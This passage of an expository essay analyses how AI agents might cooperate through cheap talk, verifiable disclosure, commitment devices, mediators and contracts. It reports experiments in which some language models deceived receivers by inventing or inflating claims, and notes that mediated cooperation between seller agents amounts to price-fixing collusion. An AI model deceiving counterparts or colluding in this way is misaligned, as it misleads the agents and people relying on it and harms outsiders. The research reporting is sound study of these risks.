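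A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the agent says "low" if it needs less than 0.3 and "high" if it needs more, and the scheduler grants the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that needs 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so it has no preference. Agents that need less prefer 0.15 and agents that need more prefer 0.65, so none of them gains by lying. If the agent wanted only 0.02 more than it needed, it could credibly distinguish five ranges. If it wanted 0.25 more, no report would be informative.

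Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) correct in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, but the theorem still holds.

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the two sides' preferences don't overlap in the way that talk requires, because A wants B to cooperate whatever A intends to do. A promise becomes believable only if the payoffs change a lot. Suppose that an agent earned 2 instead of 5 by defecting on a cooperator. Cooperation would then be the best reply to cooperation, and the two agents might use talk to agree on it. But an agent that had decided to defect would still make the same promise, because it would earn 2 if the other cooperated and only 1 if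 the other defected. A defector would have no reason to lie only if the payoff from defecting on a cooperator fell below 1.

### Why silence can give an agent away

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two groups. One follows Crawford and Sobel. The other follows 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom and assumes that senders can withhold information but cannot lie. That assumption fits an agent that can show test logs, audited accounts or signed records.

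Grossman and Milgrom found that senders who can prove what they know may reveal everything without being forced to. Suppose A hires agents for a task, and their success rates are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, all equally common. Each agent knows its own rate and can prove it with a log. A pays each agent $1 for every percentage point of success it expects from that agent.

If every agent stayed silent, A would expect 60% and pay $60. The 80% and 100% agents would do better by showing their logs. Once they do, the silent agents average 40%, so A pays them $40, and the 60% agents gain by disclosing too. The remaining 20% and 40% agents average 30%, so the 40% agents also disclose. Only the 20% agents have nothing to gain, and A can infer their rate from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

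The same reasoning could solve the problem of trust. If reliable agents can prove that they are reliable without losing anything, B can treat every agent that offers no proof as an opportunist. Agents don't have to publish their whole strategies, and no authority has to require disclosure. This is a large part of the appeal of selective disclosure for agents from different developers, who may not share a platform or a regulator.

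### When agents can keep quiet

Unravelling depends on conditions that often don't hold. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, mention three obstacles from earlier work: the receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence, disclosure may be costly, and the receiver may naively fail to infer that a silent sender is withholding unfavourable evidence.

All three affect who discloses in the hiring example. If half the agents at every success rate have no log, A can't tell an agent hiding a bad log from one without a log. In equilibrium, A pays silent agents about $51, so agents with logs showing 60% or more disclose, while the 20% and 40% agents with logs stay silent. If every agent has a log but it costs $15 to produce, a 40% agent would net $25 by disclosing and gets $30 by staying silent, so the 20% and 40% agents again stay silent. If A naively assumes that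 silent agents are average, it pays them $60, and only the 80% and 100% agents have a reason to disclose.

Unravelling can also stop because the receiver has few options. In the hiring example, A could adjust its payment whenever its beliefs changed. Suppose instead that A can only hire at a fixed price of $50 or not hire. If all agents stay silent, A expects 60% and hires. The best agents already have the job, so they gain nothing by showing their logs, and the 20% and 40% agents are hired too. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) makes this point about buyers who can only buy or not buy.

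Trust in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a choice of this kind, because B either cooperates or defects. If more than a third of agents are reliable, B may trust agents that show it nothing. Reliable agents then have no reason to prove themselves, and opportunists benefit when reliable agents stay silent. But B could also distrust every silent agent, so full disclosure is still an equilibrium. The theory again does not determine which outcome the agents reach.

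Titova and Zhang work out which outcomes are possible when the receiver has a limited number of actions to choose from. In every equilibrium, the sender does at least as well as it would by revealing everything, because otherwise it would reveal everything. The receiver must also be willing to take each action given what it has learned. Any plan that meets both conditions and assigns one action to each possible state of the world is an equilibrium.

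When the receiver has only two options and the range of possible facts is rich enough, a sender that can disclose evidence gains nothing further from being able to commit to a disclosure policy before learning the facts. Evidence can therefore sometimes replace a commitment device, although the result concerns what the sender can achieve, which may not be good for the receiver.

The receiver can lose a lot from this. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer buys the product with an add-on if she expects a quality of at least 0.75, the product alone if she expects at least 0.5, and otherwise nothing. The seller earns 1 if she buys both and, in one version, 0.6 if she buys only the product. If he always revealed the quality, he would earn 0.40 on average.

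In his best equilibrium, the seller earns about 0.61 on average. He sells the product alone when its quality is between 0.25 and 0.75. He sells the bundle when the quality is either above 0.75 or between about 0.19 and 0.25, and proves only that it lies in one of these two ranges. The average quality across them is exactly 0.75, so the buyer is just willing to take the bundle. She sometimes pays for a very poor product, even though every statement the seller makes is true. Shishkin and colleagues show that any average profit between the full-disclosure level and this maximum is possible in equilibrium.

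The opposite problem arises when the receiver can adapt so freely that it uses whatever it learns against the sender. If a buyer proves that she values an item at $80, the seller can charge her $80. Ali and colleagues study situations like this, in which a sender never gains by revealing everything, and find that partial disclosure can still help. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Without disclosure, the seller charges $50 and loses every buyer who values the item at less. If those buyers can prove that their value is below $50 without revealing the exact amount, the seller charges them $25. Those with values between $25 and $50 now buy, the seller earns more, and nobody is worse off.

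Their main theorem compares voluntary disclosure with a benchmark in which the sender commits in advance to a way of revealing information. Under their assumptions, voluntary disclosure can produce, at least approximately, every combination of payoffs that commitment can. Some of these equilibria are worse for the sender than having no evidence to show. For example, an insurance customer may be worse off if she can disclose a genetic test, because the insurer can draw conclusions when she doesn't.

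### Disclosure with conditions attached

An agent may also be unable to reveal a helpful fact without revealing a harmful one. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose that such an agent should disclose only to partners that have bound themselves not to exploit what they learn.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2, so each would reject a smaller share.

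Country 1 can offer 0.6, which avoids war whether country 2 is strong or weak and leaves country 1 with 0.4. Or it can offer 0.2. A weak country 2 would accept, leaving country 1 with 0.8. A strong one would fight, and country 1 would expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If strong and weak are equally likely, the low offer brings 0.5 on average, so country 1 makes it and sometimes ends up in a war even though some peaceful split would have left both sides better off. The low offer is better on average as long as the probability that country 2 is strong is below two thirds.

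A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows that the weak point is in one of two places. It would gain 0.1 by attacking the right place and lose 0.2 by attacking the wrong one, so it wouldn't attack without knowing which was right. After an inspection, it would offer 0.6 and then attack. If country 2 lost 0.15 in the attack, it would be left with 0.45, less than the 0.6 it expects from war. It therefore keeps the inspectors out, and unravelling fails.

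With a conditional device, country 2 admits the inspectors if and only if country 1 has committed to hand over 0.7 to a strong opponent and to leave the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2, with both gains coming entirely from avoiding the war.

Country 2 needs the inspection as well as the commitment, because a weak country 2 would also want 0.7 and would claim to be strong if nobody could check. But if country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary unravelling would be enough. The earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, suggests that AI agents could face the same problem. An agent that can prove its intentions only by sharing all the parameters of a neural network may expose information that others can exploit.

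Private information already seems to hinder machine negotiators. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which an agent learned to negotiate through reinforcement learning (training by reward) without knowing the other side's preferences. It failed to reach agreement with people more often than a model that imitated human negotiators.

The general theorem extends Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices. Each player submits a device with two parts. One selects the player's action, and the other determines who receives the player's private information. Both can depend on the other players' devices.

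1. The players have a target plan, which sets everyone's action for every combination of private facts.
2. Each device checks the others. If they are all the agreed ones, it discloses its owner's information and plays its part in the plan.
3. If one player submits a different device, the others still share their information among themselves, but not with the deviator. They use it to hold the deviator to the lowest payoff they can.

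DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it with some joint plan and it gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what that player could get while the others punished it and withheld their own information. The theorem assumes that players can reveal their exact information or nothing, that they cannot fake it, and that they all see a trustworthy source of random numbers.

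The punishers' private information needs to be kept from the deviator, who might otherwise use it to escape the punishment. In an earlier proposal by Peters and Szentes, devices disclosed information unconditionally, which left the punishers open to exploitation and supported fewer outcomes. Forges's earlier proposal had no verifiable disclosure, so it could support only plans under which nobody gains by lying. This restriction is serious because, in Myerson and Satterthwaite's bargaining model, a buyer and a seller with private valuations cannot have both an efficient outcome and a reason to be honest. When they can verify each other's claims, the devices don't have to rely on honesty.

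An auction in the earlier version of the paper shows how much the players could gain. Two firms bid for a good, the higher bid wins, and both pay what they bid. Each firm's private value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, each firm bids half the square of its value without revealing that value. A firm with a value of 0.8 then bids 0.32, wins 80% of the time and earns 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 on average. With conditional devices, the firms could reveal their values to each other, and the one with the lower value would bid nothing. The other could win with a tiny bid, so a firm with a value of 0.8 would earn almost 0.64 on average. The auctioneer, who has no device, would lose nearly all its revenue.

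### Conditional disclosure in programs

The theorem's devices recognise only the exact devices on the agreed list, so they are as brittle as Tennenholtz's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapted Oesterheld's method, in which a program usually simulates its opponent but occasionally cooperates without checking.

Their program decides whether to disclose to each other player and which action to take. It usually simulates the other programs first. It discloses to those that disclose in return and play their part, and it follows the plan if all the others do. With a small probability *e*, it discloses or cooperates without this check. But a program may need the other players' private information to compute its part in the plan, so it can't simply cooperate on its own. The programs therefore share random numbers that make them all skip the check at the same level of simulation. They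 can't detect which level they are on, so they can't distinguish a simulation from real play.

When every player uses this program, they all follow the plan with certainty. A player that switches to another program can gain at most *u*((1 − *e*)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where *u* is 5, this is about 0.10 when *e* is 0.01 and 0.54 when *e* is 0.05. The program sometimes has to cut a simulation short, so there is a low probability that it will punish a player that would have cooperated.

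Computation may be a bigger obstacle. The simulations are guaranteed to stop only once the random number has been below *e* at two levels in a row. On average that takes about 420 levels when *e* is 0.05, and the number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of levels. The programs would probably have to store and reuse results to be practical.

Reading the code could also reveal the private information the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules and showing only the strategy. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other fully and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. The box would not need to exercise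 judgement, but both sides would have to trust it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and power to commit that the theorem assumes, and they describe their framework as an ideal standard. They think neural networks could learn parts of the program but leave open how, and they warn that agents from developers who haven't coordinated may not understand each other's commitments. Their result is a strong case for building conditional disclosure but little evidence that anyone can build it soon.

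### Language models that check each other's claims

AI agents can already exchange claims and check some of them. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested how well agents do this with a game called MixTalk. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each given as a score from 0 to 4. The sender chooses which scores to claim, truthfully or not, and adds a short persuasive statement. The receiver has tools that can check half of the facts, but can make only a limited number of checks, some of them unreliable, before estimating all the scores.

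The receiver earns more reward for accurate estimates but loses some for each check. The sender loses some reward for each claim. It gains from accurate estimates of some facts and from high estimates of others, so the players' interests partly overlap. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that episode. It faces no such penalty for staying silent or for exaggerating facts that the receiver can't check.

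Mahmud and colleagues had five language models play both roles against one another in 30 versions of the game, with 90 episodes for each pairing at each size. These are the average scores in the games with 12 facts:

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks as receiver | Payoff as receiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
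| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. Kimi was the best sender but a poor receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. But GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both roles, so the evidence for this pattern comes from the other four models, which are too few to establish a general trade-off.

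The receivers' scores also have a simpler explanation, which is that the better receivers mostly checked less. A receiver's payoff is almost exactly its accuracy minus what it spent on checks, and the models were nearly equal in accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini judged the facts about as well as the others but spent so much on checks that its payoff was negative.

Lying brought senders a slightly higher payoff. Kimi, which often invented or inflated scores, earned 0.53 as a sender in these games, while GPT-4.1-mini, which never misstated a score it claimed, earned 0.47. The comparison is rough because GPT-4.1-mini also left out far more facts. In the games with 24 facts, receivers caught Kimi's false claims more often and Grok overtook it. The instructions told senders to be persuasive and to maximise their own payoff, so the results are better evidence of how well these models can deceive than of how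 often they would choose to.

To see what verification contributes, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game between Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, Grok invented and exaggerated much more, and GPT-5-mini's estimates were least accurate. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, invention largely stopped and the estimates were most accurate, but Grok mentioned mainly the favourable facts. Unravelling should prevent this kind of withholding, and the cost of making claims may be one reason it didn't.

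Receivers can learn to check more efficiently. Mahmud and colleagues identified the best receiver in each episode and calculated how often these receivers checked each kind of claim and how much they spent. They then added these figures and a spending limit to Grok's instructions as a receiver. In the games with 24 facts, its checking costs fell by almost 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. In the smaller games, its payoff rose by less than 1%.

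## The case for contracts and mediators

Code, signals and evidence all help an agent learn about its partner. Supporters of contracts and mediators would instead rely on an institution outside the agents, much as strangers who trade through an escrow service rely on the service rather than on each other. If the institution makes defection unprofitable, even an opportunist does best by cooperating, so nobody needs to find out which agents are opportunists.

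### A mediator that acts for both players

A mediator is a third party with a published rule that acts for every player who delegates to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied mediators that players are free to ignore. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Each player then has three options:

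| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A delegates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A earns 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B acts for itself, A earns the same by delegating as by defecting, because the mediator then defects on A's behalf. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and is sometimes better. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose counterpart defects earns 1 whether it delegates or defects.

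The mediator supports cooperation as Tennenholtz's program does, but it is not brittle like that program, which cooperates only with its copy. The mediator's rule depends on who has delegated to it, which is directly visible to it, so two agents with completely different code can both use it.

Monderer and Tennenholtz wanted outcomes that are stable when players deviate together as well as alone. With more players, even single deviations limit the rules a mediator can use. Suppose three players each have 1 point, which they can keep or put into a common fund. The fund grows by half, and all three share it equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.5. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the third gets 2. If a mediator contributed for any two delegators, each player could therefore gain by withdrawing. To prevent this, the mediator must contribute only when all three delegate,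 so one refusal ends cooperation for the whole group.

Mediators can also differ in how much information they have. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared mediators with different information and found a natural class that can secure fair and efficient outcomes, even against groups that deviate together. A navigation service that chooses routes for its users is a familiar example of a routing mediator.

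### A contract that makes defection expensive

A contract lets each agent choose its own actions but changes their payoffs. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a player who defects transfers 3 points to the other. If both defect, the transfers cancel.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now earns 3 by cooperating, whatever B does, and only 2 or 1 by defecting. Any payment above 2 would be enough, because a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. When both cooperate, neither pays.

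The contract takes effect only if both sign it. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, since both would defect without a contract. If B refuses, A's signature makes no difference. So both agents can still end up defecting if each expects the other to refuse.

### Why one-sided promises fail

Promises to reward each other might seem to make a joint contract unnecessary. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 points for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each earns 3. An agent that defects on a cooperator earns 5 but has to pay 2, so it gains nothing by defecting.

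Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that such promises do not always lead to an efficient outcome, even when they bind and everyone knows all the payoffs. Each player prefers to make a different promise. Suppose B still offers 2 points for A's cooperation, but A now promises B 1.1 points for every cooperative act, including A's own. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
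| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| A defects | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

A's promise to pay B if A itself cooperates cancels more than half of the reward that B offered it, so A now does better by defecting whatever B does. B's best reply is to cooperate, because it then receives 1.1 points instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. A earns 3.9 instead of 3, so the original pair of promises was not an equilibrium.

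A player's solo payoff, in Jackson and Wilkie's term, is the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. In general, promises between two players can support an outcome only if it gives each of them at least this much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, each player's solo payoff is 4, so the two would need at least 8 points between them. Mutual cooperation produces only 6, so promises cannot support it.

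One-sided promises work better when agents only need to coordinate. Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new data format. They get 2 points each if both choose the new one, 1 each if both choose the old one, and nothing if they differ. A can promise to pay B 2 points if B adopts the new format and A does not. B then gets 2 from the new format whatever A does, so B adopts it and A follows. The promise removes the worse equilibrium, and A never has to pay. But Jackson and Wilkie also give a game in which allowing promises destroys an efficient equilibrium.

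They expect institutions to emerge where promises fail, such as limits on what players may promise, third parties that hold bonds, and binding adjudication. Earlier economists had found that promised payments lead to efficient outcomes, but they had allowed players to pay only for what others do. A platform could impose the same limit, which would rule out the promise A used above.

### Contracts that both sides accept

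Another solution is to require every agent's consent before a contract binds anyone. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) prove that under this rule, if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the highest possible total payoff. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is a best reply even in situations that never arise, which excludes empty threats. The theorem covers games with many steps, provided that every agent can observe the full state.

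Mutual defection can disappear if A proposes a contract that B can only accept or refuse. If B refuses, both defect and earn 1. Suppose the contract requires a defector to pay 3, and also requires B to pay A 1.9 in any case. Both would then cooperate, and A would earn 4.9 and B 1.1. B accepts because 1.1 is more than 1. B might threaten to refuse unless it gets a larger share, but A can ignore the threat because B would lose 0.1 by carrying it out. A will not settle for mutual defection when it can make such an offer.

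The folk theorems for programs and commitment devices do not establish whether agents will cooperate. Here they do cooperate, but the proposer takes nearly all the gain. The rule for who may propose therefore largely determines how the gain is divided, and agents from rival firms may find it as hard to agree on that rule as on the division itself.

Haupt and colleagues tested their method in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources, using agents that learned each game by trial and error. Language models can instead read a contract and decide whether to sign it, or write one themselves.

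### Language models that write their own contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators and contracts with two ways of using past behaviour, repetition and reputation. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, and told each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0; the three-player game with a common fund described above, known as a public goods game; the Traveller's Dilemma; and the Trust game. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly,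 until both name 2. In the Trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who multiplies it, then shares the proceeds or keeps them. Each gets 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if neither does.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met new partners and saw those partners' records. A more detailed version of reputation also showed the records of the partners' earlier partners.

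Under mediation and contracts, each model first wrote a proposal. A proposed mediator specified one action for each possible number of delegators. A proposed contract specified a payment to or from a player for each action the player might take. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each model could still act for itself instead of delegating, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

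Tewolde and colleagues prove that these mechanisms can all secure cooperation in theory. For any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts each have a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs. Repetition and detailed reputation do too if further rounds are likely enough.

- The mediator plays the preferred outcome if everyone delegates. Otherwise, it plays the original equilibrium for those who did.
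- The contract lets each player who does its part collect a large sum from every other player. If all do their part, these sums cancel, while a player who doesn't pays the others and collects nothing.

In both proofs, the players all propose this arrangement, vote only for it and go back to the original equilibrium if it loses. But it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse every arrangement and defect. The theorem gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another, yet the models' results differed widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are the average points that Tewolde and colleagues report, converted to this scale.

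| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Detailed reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

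Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, so goodwill cannot explain the later cooperation. When the models explained their choices under the mechanisms, they mostly cited their own payoff and the other players' best replies. This is the strongest evidence for the institutional view, whose supporters claim that selfish agents will cooperate under the right rules.

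The ranking of the top three mechanisms is less certain. Contracts lead mainly because of the public goods game. In the other three games they scored about the same as mediation, and in the Trust game repetition did best. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, and the margins of error for the mediation and contract averages overlap.

Tewolde and colleagues attribute the better overall results of contracts to GPT-4o and Qwen often failing to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Failing to delegate probably did the most harm in the public goods game, where a sound mediator needs all three players. Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to simulate a population in which better-scoring models become more common. The averages for repetition,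 mediation and contracts all rose to about 1, while the average without a mechanism fell to 0.02.

Most of the proposals were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust game, between 80% and 89% of the proposed mediators made cooperation through joint delegation a Nash equilibrium. The rates were about 22% lower in the other two games. Among the proposed contracts, 94% in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The Trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%.

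A bad proposal can look cooperative, like the mediator in one of the paper's sample prompts, which cooperates for a lone delegator as well as for two. If A delegates to it, B would defect and collect 5 under the standard payoffs. But voting lets the players reject such proposals, and the group needs only one good one. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval between 70% and 90% of the time, with the exceptions being mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the Trust game. Once a contract had won the vote, all the players signed it at even higher rates.

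Contracts can divide the gains unevenly, which the overall averages don't show, and an agent can apparently lose by signing one. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. Claude's average is very uncertain (±0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

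Contracts were also less useful when the models needed only to coordinate. In a fifth game, the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but neither wants to try it alone. The models averaged 3.67 points out of 5 without any mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and more than 4.7 with each of the other mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for the weaker models.

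Cooperation among the players can harm people outside the game. In the Traveller's Dilemma, cooperating means keeping prices high, so a mediator that secures cooperation helps two sellers fix prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion. A high score in their experiment is good for the agents, but whether it is good for anyone else depends on what the agents are cooperating to do.

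### Who would enforce the agreement

In *CoopEval*, the experimenters' software carried out every mediator's rule and every contract exactly, and it always had access to every action the models took. Agents that trade with each other would need someone else to do this. Jackson and Wilkie mention reputation, bonds held by a third party and the courts as ways to enforce promised payments, and they assume that a court can observe what the players did.

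The operator of a shared platform is best placed to enforce agreements between the agents on it. On Anthropic's internal platform, for example, a monitor already checks each action before it takes effect. An operator with that power could block a forbidden action or move credits between accounts. Agents on different companies' platforms have no common operator, and an operator whose own agents trade on the platform is not a neutral judge.

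A court can order the company behind an agent to pay, but a lawsuit costs far more than most small transactions between agents are worth. A bond avoids the need to collect money later. In the example above, each agent would deposit 3 points with a third party before play and lose them if it defected. A bond also works when an agent has no other assets, or when its owner could shut it down and start another under a new name. The holder still has to decide whether the agent defected. Smart contracts, programs that hold and release payments automatically, and secure hardware might reduce the need to trust the holder, if agents can verify what these systems do.

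Ganglmair, Klix and Shin (2025) point out that designing and enforcing formal contracts takes resources, and they treat trust and contracts as complements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation raises each agent's payoff by 2, so a contract is not worth signing if writing and enforcing it lowers each side's payoff by more than 2. Reusing standard contracts across thousands of agents would reduce the drafting needed for each agreement, but someone would still have to investigate individual disputes.

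A mediator avoids some of these disputes because it acts for the delegators and so doesn't have to find out what they did. But it has to control the relevant action. If the two purchasing agents let a mediator exchange their price data, B could still put stale prices into its file before handing it over, and the mediator would send that file to A as agreed. The agents also have to trust the mediator to follow its published rule, and anyone who gains control of the mediator can act for both of them.

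### When the enforcer sees only part of what happened

Contracts depend more on observation. Suppose an enforcer detects a defection with probability *d* and never accuses an agent that cooperated. If the contract makes a detected defector pay *t*, an agent that defects on a cooperator earns 5 − *dt* on average. Cooperating would earn it 3, so *t* must be at least 2/*d*. A payment of 4 is enough if the enforcer detects half of all defections, but the payment must be at least 20 if it detects only one in ten.

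In theory, a larger penalty can therefore make up for poor detection. But each agent would have to deposit 20 points for a transaction in which it hopes to gain 2, and many agents would not have that much.

Mistaken accusations raise the payment needed to deter defection. Suppose the enforcer also penalises a cooperative agent with probability *f*, and the money still goes to the other player. The payment must then be at least 2/(*d* − *f*). With *d* at 0.5, the minimum is 5 when *f* is 0.1 and 20 when *f* is 0.4. If the enforcer penalises cooperators as often as defectors, no payment deters defection.

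The agents' mistaken payments to each other cancel on average, but the contract gives each agent a reason to make the other look guilty. Sending the penalties to a third party would remove this temptation, but cooperative agents would then lose *ft* on average. With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, a penalty of 5 means they lose 0.5 and keep 2.5. With *f* at 0.3, the penalty has to be 10, so they lose 3 and keep nothing, and would do better to defect without a contract. Such a contract is worth signing only if a defector is more than twice as likely as a cooperator to pay the penalty.

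An enforcer may also be unable to see the important part of an action. For example, it might be able to check that B sent a price file with today's date, but not the prices themselves. B can then put today's date on stale prices, and no penalty for a wrong date will stop it. A better contract might tie B's payment to how well A's purchases turned out, but those results also depend on the market, so the contract would again risk penalising an honest agent.

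Haupt and colleagues' guarantee of the highest total payoff requires full observability, so it does not cover such cases. They prove that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare under partial observability. This supports using indirect measures such as A's purchasing results, but does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate fully.

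## The case that commitments can cause conflict

Programs, disclosure devices, contracts and mediators all let agents bind themselves in advance. Critics argue that agents can use this power to make demands as easily as promises. If two agents commit to incompatible demands, neither can back down, and both may end up worse off than if they had been unable to commit.

### Why it pays to commit first

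The Prisoner's Dilemma hides this problem because mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for. Agents often have to divide a gain as well as create one. Suppose that A and B can share a computer cluster, and that each can insist on the larger share or yield:

| | B yields | B insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A insists | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B yields, A earns 4 by insisting and 3 by yielding. If B insists, A earns 0 by insisting and 2 by yielding. As in Chicken, each agent's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. There are two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields, and each agent prefers the one in which it insists.

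The first agent to commit visibly therefore gets 4, like the driver who throws out the steering wheel. If each commits before seeing the other's commitment, both get 0.

Agents may commit even when they know about this risk. Suppose both will yield if neither commits, and A believes that B will commit with probability *q*. A gets 4(1 − *q*) on average by committing and 3 − *q* by not committing, so A does better by committing if *q* is below one third. If each agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will commit, each expects 3.2 from committing and 2.8 from not committing, so both commit and get nothing.

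Even a short delay in communication can lead AI agents to make incompatible commitments. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that the two demands add up to 120%.

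The agents' underlying problem is equilibrium selection, which means settling on the same equilibrium when a game has several. The commitment folk theorem doesn't solve it, because conditional devices can support more than one outcome. Each agent can guarantee itself only 2 in this game, so the payoffs could be 3 each, 4 and 2, or 2 and 4. Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even extremely capable agents might start from different assumptions or use different reasoning shortcuts, and so make incompatible demands.

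### When the hard line spreads

Insisting looks successful when few agents do it, so others have reason to copy it. Suppose agents meet at random, and a share *x* always insists while the rest always yield. Insisters then earn 4 − 4*x* on average, and yielders earn 3 − *x*.

| Share that insists | Insisters earn | Yielders earn | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.60 | 2.90 | 2.97 |
| One third | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
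| 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 |

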